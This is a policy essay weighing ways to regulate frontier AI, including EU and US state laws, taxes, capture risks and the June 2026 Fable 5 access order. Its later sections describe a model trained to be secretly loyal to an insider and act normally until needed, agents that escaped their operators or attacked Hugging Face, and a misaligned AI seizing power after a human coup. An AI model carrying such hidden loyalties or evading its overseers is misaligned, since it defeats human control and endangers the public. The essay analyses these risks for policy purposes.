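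A proposal can be good even if its backers have a commercial motive. The potters who asked for limits on child labour also wanted to stop cheaper rivals from undercutting them, and the children still benefited. But because of that motive, Congress should write the thresholds and exemptions with advice from people who have no financial stake in them.

Amodei also wants to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to cut off remote access from China to data centres abroad. According to InfoCom, he argues that a longer American lead would give companies room to develop their models more carefully. The lead would have that effect only if American law also restrained companies from using it to go faster.

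### Laws already in force

Most existing AI laws require companies to test and disclose. Hardly any limit how fast they may go.

The broadest law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market has had to document it, give certain information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the largest models, those presumed to pose "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine offenders up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. American and Chinese companies face the same duties if they sell in Europe, so none gains much there by skipping the tests. But the Act has far fewer rules for models that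 a company uses only for its own research.

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who report safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements from January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Both laws let outsiders see whether a company has kept its own promises, which makes a broken promise more embarrassing. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the largest developers.

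Illinois regulates particular uses of AI. Since January 2026, employers have had to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. An August 2025 law bars AI from conducting therapy with patients or making therapeutic decisions on its own, and leaves both to licensed professionals. A clinic in Illinois cannot undercut its competitors by replacing its therapists with software, so this modest law deals with competition between AI and people more directly than any of the frontier laws.

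| Measure | Main requirement | Does it reduce the penalty for care? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Documentation, and testing and incident reports for the largest models | Yes for testing, but it sets no speed limit |
| California and New York frontier laws | Published safety plans and incident reports | Slightly, by making careless companies easier to identify |
| Illinois therapy law | A licensed person makes therapeutic decisions | Yes, within one profession and one state |
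| Executive Order 14409 | No compulsory tests for the gravest dangers | Hardly |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Only while every company keeps its word |

President Trump's executive order is much weaker than a law. In June, Axios reported that Amodei wanted the order to make tests for the most serious risks compulsory. Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. The accord may still help prepare for a law, since companies that already have auditors would find compulsory audits less of a burden.

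The states could lose some of their influence. An earlier order from December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new requirements in those areas. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would not override stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

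Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, wants one national standard because differing state laws are costly, especially for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but objects to a bill that would restrict what states can do for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A single standard creates fair competition whether it is strict or lax. A national minimum that states can exceed is safer, particularly because a strict rule in a state as large as California can influence what companies do everywhere.

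### Making it less profitable to remove people

None of the frontier laws would prevent gradual disempowerment by companies using models that had passed every test. Amodei's essay gives an ordinary-looking example of this process. He wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible, for security reasons, and that Claude had sped this up. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day. Nobody did anything wrong, but work moved from other companies' staff to a system that needs fewer people.

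To slow this process, a law has to cut the growth advantage of AI-run firms and keep it small. The most direct way is to require human approval for particular decisions, such as dismissing an employee, refusing a loan, cutting off a benefit or denying medical care. The European AI Act will require human oversight of many systems that make such decisions, including those that sort job applicants. If every bank must employ someone to review refusals, no bank can grow faster by doing without reviewers. But banks will still compete over how quickly their reviewers work. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each case gets through 240 in an eight-hour day, while one who spends two seconds could approve 14,400. A useful law would have to limit the number of cases per reviewer, give reviewers the information they need, and check whether they ever disagree with the machine. These rules would make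 some services slower and more expensive, and they make most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

Liability has a less certain effect. Employers normally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, but LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that this rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort, a wrong for which a court can award damages. An AI agent has no legal duties to break, so a victim may struggle to use the rule against the agent's owner. Legislators could give agents legal duties, or hold whoever runs an agent responsible for the harm it does, as many countries do with the keepers of dangerous animals. Either rule would raise the cost of unsupervised AI if it caused more accidents than supervised AI, but a company that replaced its whole staff with AI would owe no damages if nobody was hurt.

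Compulsory insurance would help with companies too poor to pay for the damage they cause. But requiring full cover can also stop projects worth having, because the firm pays for all of the harm and receives little of the benefit. The firm in the earlier example stood to gain 1, while society would gain 100 if all went well and lose 10,000 in a disaster. At a 0.5% risk, an insurer covering the whole loss would charge at least 50, so the firm would give up the project, although society could expect to come out ahead by 49.5. For the worst disasters, nobody could sell the insurance. The United States makes nuclear power companies buy a limited amount of cover and share the cost of larger accidents among themselves, and it caps their total liability. Something similar could work for serious but survivable AI accidents.

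Several of these measures would depend on knowing whose agent did what, because liability requires a defendant. A law could require every AI agent that trades, signs contracts or contacts the public to carry a registered identity linked to a responsible person or company, like a car's number plate. When agents attacked Hugging Face, it noticed before OpenAI did, and reliable identification might have put the two companies in touch sooner. However, agents that have escaped their operators would be the least likely to identify themselves. Registration alone also wouldn't reduce the growth advantage, since an honest company could easily register a million agents.

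Legislators could also require that people run companies. Delaware, where most large American corporations are incorporated, already requires directors to be human. Its more flexible limited liability companies have no boards unless their owners want them, and some legal scholars argue that software could effectively control such a company. Closing that gap would impose little burden, but a human board could still approve whatever its AI recommends. The law would have more effect if it required directors to understand and record their reasons for major decisions, though this would slow every company somewhat. In Critch's story, boards cancelled their meetings because their rivals had done so. A legal duty to hold meetings would have kept companies from gaining an advantage by cancelling them.

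Political spending is a separate danger, because rich AI companies could pay for campaigns against every other measure on this list. Federal law has banned American companies from giving money directly to candidates for federal office since 1907, but in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that they may spend as much as they like on their own political messages. Congress could probably require companies to disclose that spending, and might be able to ban AI agents from making political donations on their own initiative. A general limit on AI companies' political spending would probably require a reversal by the Court or a constitutional amendment. Such limits would help voters keep the power to slow the growth of AI-run firms, though the limits themselves would not slow it.

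### Taxes and ownership

American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or $4,590 a year for someone earning $60,000, but no such tax on software that does the same job. A government could abolish this tax and raise the money from the profits of AI-run firms instead, which would make people cheaper to employ and leave those firms with less to reinvest. If the firms grew by 30% a year entirely by reinvesting profits, a tax of one third on the profits would cut their growth to 20%. In the earlier growth example, they would produce half of all output after about 34 years instead of 21.5.

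That is a larger effect than most safety rules could achieve, but it depends on tax inspectors being able to recognise an AI-run firm. A company could employ a few people and claim to be human-run. A tax based on the share of income that goes to wages would be harder to avoid, but it would also fall on power stations and other businesses that never needed many workers. Highly automated firms could also move abroad and sell their goods back to the country that taxed them. The European Union has faced a similar problem with carbon, and since January 2026 it has charged importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the emissions from making them. A charge on goods made by AI would be much harder to administer, because a steel bar looks the same whether people or AI ran the mill.

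Anthropic has proposed other economic measures, including capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when workers lose a job and have to take one with lower pay. It could spare many families hardship, but it wouldn't make employers keep their workers, and it might make mass dismissals easier to defend. Tax incentives for employing people could narrow the growth gap if they lasted. Capital accounts would give people a share of the profits that go to the owners of machines, but wouldn't slow the machines' expansion.

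Such ownership could still protect people's political position, depending on who controls it. Alaska has put part of its oil income into a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut that year's dividend by about half, and the state's highest court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money. Residents could still vote politicians out at the next election, but their income depended on a decision by the state. Shares that citizens hold in their own names would be harder to take away, and a government that relied on taxing the dividends would have to ask citizens for the money openly. Parliament could still change the law, but only by taking something from almost every voter.

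## Could intervention make things worse?

Nearly every measure considered so far gives somebody new powers. An agency could block a model, inspectors could enter data centres, and treaty members could decide who gets chips. Many people who don't want AI to run society still object to these powers because they fear that officials or favoured companies would abuse them, or that dangerous work would move to places with weaker safeguards.

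### Who would control the only permitted AI?

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the American economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian states had not lasted longer. He argued that the reason was rarely popular revolt and more often a change of leader. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors relaxed the system because they believed in it less and could see that freer countries were getting richer. New technology could make such a change less likely by lengthening a ruler's life or helping him choose loyal heirs, and under a world government there would be no freer countries for comparison. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't shrink, and rose to 25% if only one was left.

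By this reasoning, a treaty is much safer than a world government, because people can still compare the member countries and move between them. An international body that owned the only advanced AI would come closer to what Caplan feared.

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) explains how a dangerous technology could lead to surveillance of everyone. He imagines a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and an electric current. Threats of punishment wouldn't stop a person who wanted to die, so the police would have to catch people before they acted. One way would be to make everyone wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that computers monitor. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. He warns that such a system could also make tyranny easier.

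For now, AI inspectors can monitor data centres and leave homes alone. But if the compute needed for AI keeps falling, a single chip might one day be enough. A government that still wanted to enforce its limit might then have to search offices and homes.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's answer, on the website If Anyone Builds It, is to stop better chips and methods from being developed. It argues that if governments act now, a ban need not intrude on the average person's life more than nuclear controls do. Governments banned chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and a superintelligence treaty would bind governments as well as companies.

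The comparison with nuclear controls is convincing for hardware, since nuclear inspections directly affect very few people. It is less convincing for research. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, and dropped the case only after similar material appeared elsewhere. Few people have an innocent use for a bomb design, but better AI methods are useful in hospitals and universities, so keeping them secret would affect many more people.

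*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could seize a country. A president could use AI systems that obey only him to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. Or an insider at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to him and to behave normally until he needed it. If that model helped build its successors, they could inherit the loyalty, and an army might buy them. A small group with sole access to the best systems could also put huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design before anyone else had anything similar.

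A government that closed every private laboratory but kept one for itself would create this kind of sole access. A ban that also bound the government would prevent it, provided outsiders could check that the government complied. The danger of a coup therefore depends more on who is exempt from the ban than on how strict it is.

### Rules that suit the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and that many critics suspected capture. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from his rules. A post on X, reprinted by Hot Air (2026), renamed his first essay "We Must Regulate My Competition".

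Hot Air complains that nearly all the experts who could act as outside evaluators belong to a movement that Anthropic and its backers fund. The pool of qualified people is certainly small, though the article also makes personal allegations without giving evidence. It repeats a claim that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers models trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. Amodei denies wanting to burden smaller companies. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up could afford that, so if the claim is true, the legislation covers companies far from the frontier.

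The critics disagree about Anthropic's motive. Karpf thought it wanted to protect its lead, but according to another post in Hot Air's article, it is falling behind and wants rivals to wait. Neither theory shows that the rules would be bad.

Similar suspicions predate the November essay and come from both left and right. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) also quotes his prediction that companies would queue for approval of their models as drivers queue for licences. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) argues that Anthropic benefits from suspicion of openly released models because it sells closed ones. On the left, Noah (2026) wants regulation but would not leave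 it to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*).

Other industries show that capture is a real danger and that the risk depends on the type of rule. Between 1950 and 1974 the American Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic flights, and it granted none. In 1978 Congress began to remove the Board's control over routes and fares. Another agency kept its safety rules, and flying became cheaper and safer. Established firms seem to find it easier to exploit rules about who may enter a market than rules about how everyone must operate.

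Capture can also make safety rules too weak. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Evaluators who work inside AI companies could similarly become too close to those companies.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. AI evaluators could work under similar rules, and those rules would matter more than whether Amodei's motives are pure.

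### The June 2026 access order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign nationals anywhere, including its own staff, from using either model. Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

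Officials had some reason to worry. Writing in Persuasion, Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency as saying that an earlier Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for stopping access first and arguing about technical details later. Delay could have been harmful if the government was right.

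But the government's letter to Anthropic did not explain the specific security concern. Anthropic said every model it tested, including its own older models and China's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in the report. The company clearly stood to benefit from this result, though it also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. One of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreigner. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also questions whether making a model available counts as releasing controlled technology.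 According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

On 26 June the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. On 30 June it withdrew the order restricting Mythos 5, with Lutnick citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

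For 18 days, a few officials decided which organisations could use some of the world's most capable AI, and they did not have to publish their evidence. They may have acted in good faith, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. But the same power would let a less scrupulous government reward its friends and cut off its critics. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Such a law could let an official suspend a model for, say, two weeks, but require a judge's approval for anything longer.

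### Where would the work go?

Restricting an activity in one place can push it to another, but this doesn't always make the world more dangerous. If a company barred from offering AI therapy in Illinois sells it in a neighbouring state instead, total harm may stay the same but fall on different patients. The harm from losing control of AI would cross borders, so moving a dangerous training run to an equally careful country would leave everyone exposed to the same risk, though it would change who profited and who held the resulting power.

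The overall risk rises if the work moves to someone more careless. Take a frontier project with a 2% chance of causing a global disaster, an invented figure. A new law cuts this to 1% for projects that stay, but a share *f* of projects moves to a country where the chance is 6%. The average risk for each project is then

(1 − *f*) × 1% + *f* × 6%

which is below the original 2% only if fewer than a fifth of projects move. If a shortage of chips halved the risk from the projects that moved, by preventing half of them from ever finishing, the law would reduce the average risk as long as fewer than half moved. Export controls on chips can therefore make a domestic limit safer.

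Controls on finished software are much weaker. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but a 1999 survey at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the restrictions the following year. Users who lost access to Fable 5 could likewise switch to another model, and if that model could do the same damage, the order did not prevent that damage.

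Hot Air argues that Amodei's proposals would restrain only American laboratories, and cites a Chinese model that came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. Shortly before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a road map towards recursive self-improvement. These examples show that an American limit wouldn't stop all such work, but they don't show that Chinese projects would speed up if American ones slowed down. Chinese projects might also slow down if they depend on copying American advances.

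Secret projects are more worrying because fewer outsiders can spot mistakes in them, and it was an outside company that noticed OpenAI's agents in July. A secret government project would also combine careless development with the sole access that makes a coup easier. Whether a ban increased the overall risk would depend on how many secret projects it created and how many open ones it prevented.

### Checks on the people in charge

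Courts can stop some abuses. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a security risk or compel it to cooperate. The government then applied the label, told federal agencies to stop using Claude and barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the broad measures "illegal and baseless" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, though the military remained free to choose another supplier.

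That judgment came six months after the first penalties. A customer sued over the June access order within two weeks (The Next Web, 2026), and the government withdrew the order a week later. Court challenges that take weeks or months can protect a company from a vindictive minister, but they would be of little use against a coup that was over in a weekend.

Expiry dates force governments to justify their powers again. Congress put one on the Patriot Act's power to demand business records, and the power lapsed in 2020 when lawmakers couldn't agree on renewing it. But Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler rule without parliament, also had an expiry date, set at four years, and a parliament under Nazi control renewed it in 1937. An expiry date works only while lawmakers are free to refuse renewal. Expiry dates also suit powers of surveillance and secrecy better than a ban on superintelligence,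 because the ban could lapse when it was most needed.

In an interview quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei said a single government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could" and suggested joint oversight by several elected governments. Joint oversight would make it harder for one leader to take over, but it would be slow, and governments outside the group might see it as a threat.

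### Strengthening defences instead

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to reduce the need for such powers. His 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and "acc" for acceleration. Society would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on one authority. His examples include better indoor air filters against epidemics, software that programmers can prove free of certain faults, and systems that let people with different politics check misleading posts together.

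These tools would be useful under almost any AI policy, and they give a ruler little extra power. They work best against dangers that defenders can outpace. They would help much less against an AI that improved itself inside a laboratory, or if people gradually handed their institutions to well-behaved machines. If Bostrom is right that some inventions give attackers an overwhelming advantage, spreading those inventions widely would be disastrous.

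Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough. In January 2025 he suggested legal liability first and, if that failed, a way to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, and each signature would apply to every chip at once. One corrupt body could shut down everyone's chips, but it couldn't keep its own running while others stopped. This would guard against a power grab better than an off switch controlled by one government, though it depends on chips that nobody can tamper with.

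### Human tyranny and loss of control

Human tyrannies have so far been temporary, partly because rulers die and need other people to obey them. AI could remove both limits, so a tyranny might last as long as loss of control would. A human ruler would probably keep some people alive and might one day relent, while a misaligned superintelligence might do neither. But the ruler might also be cruel, and Caplan suggested that endless totalitarianism could be worse than extinction. Everyone except the ruler would in effect have lost control already, since they couldn't correct the institutions that AI ran for him.

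A person's attempt to seize power with AI could also lead to an AI takeover. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily use other people to keep those systems in check. A misaligned system could then take power itself. Someone who feared only machines might centralise AI to stop a race, and so make this kind of takeover more likely.

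| Safeguard | Against human tyranny | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A ban that binds governments too | Helps, because nobody gains sole access | Helps, if inspectors can enforce it |
| One secret national project | Makes it easier | May reduce racing, but hides mistakes |
| Independent tests for hidden loyalties and goals | Help | Help |
| People in essential military and civil posts | Help, because they can refuse orders | Help, because they can run things without AI |
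| A pause that several separate bodies control | Helps, because no one body can exempt itself | Helps, if it works quickly enough |
| Constant surveillance of citizens | Makes it easier | Might help if dangerous AI became cheap to build |
| Open release of the most capable models | Helps, by spreading power | Harmful if those models are dangerous |

The two fears conflict only in the rows on secret projects, surveillance and open release. A government that wants people to trust its limits on AI could begin with the other four rows, and open its own laboratories to the same inspections it imposes on companies.
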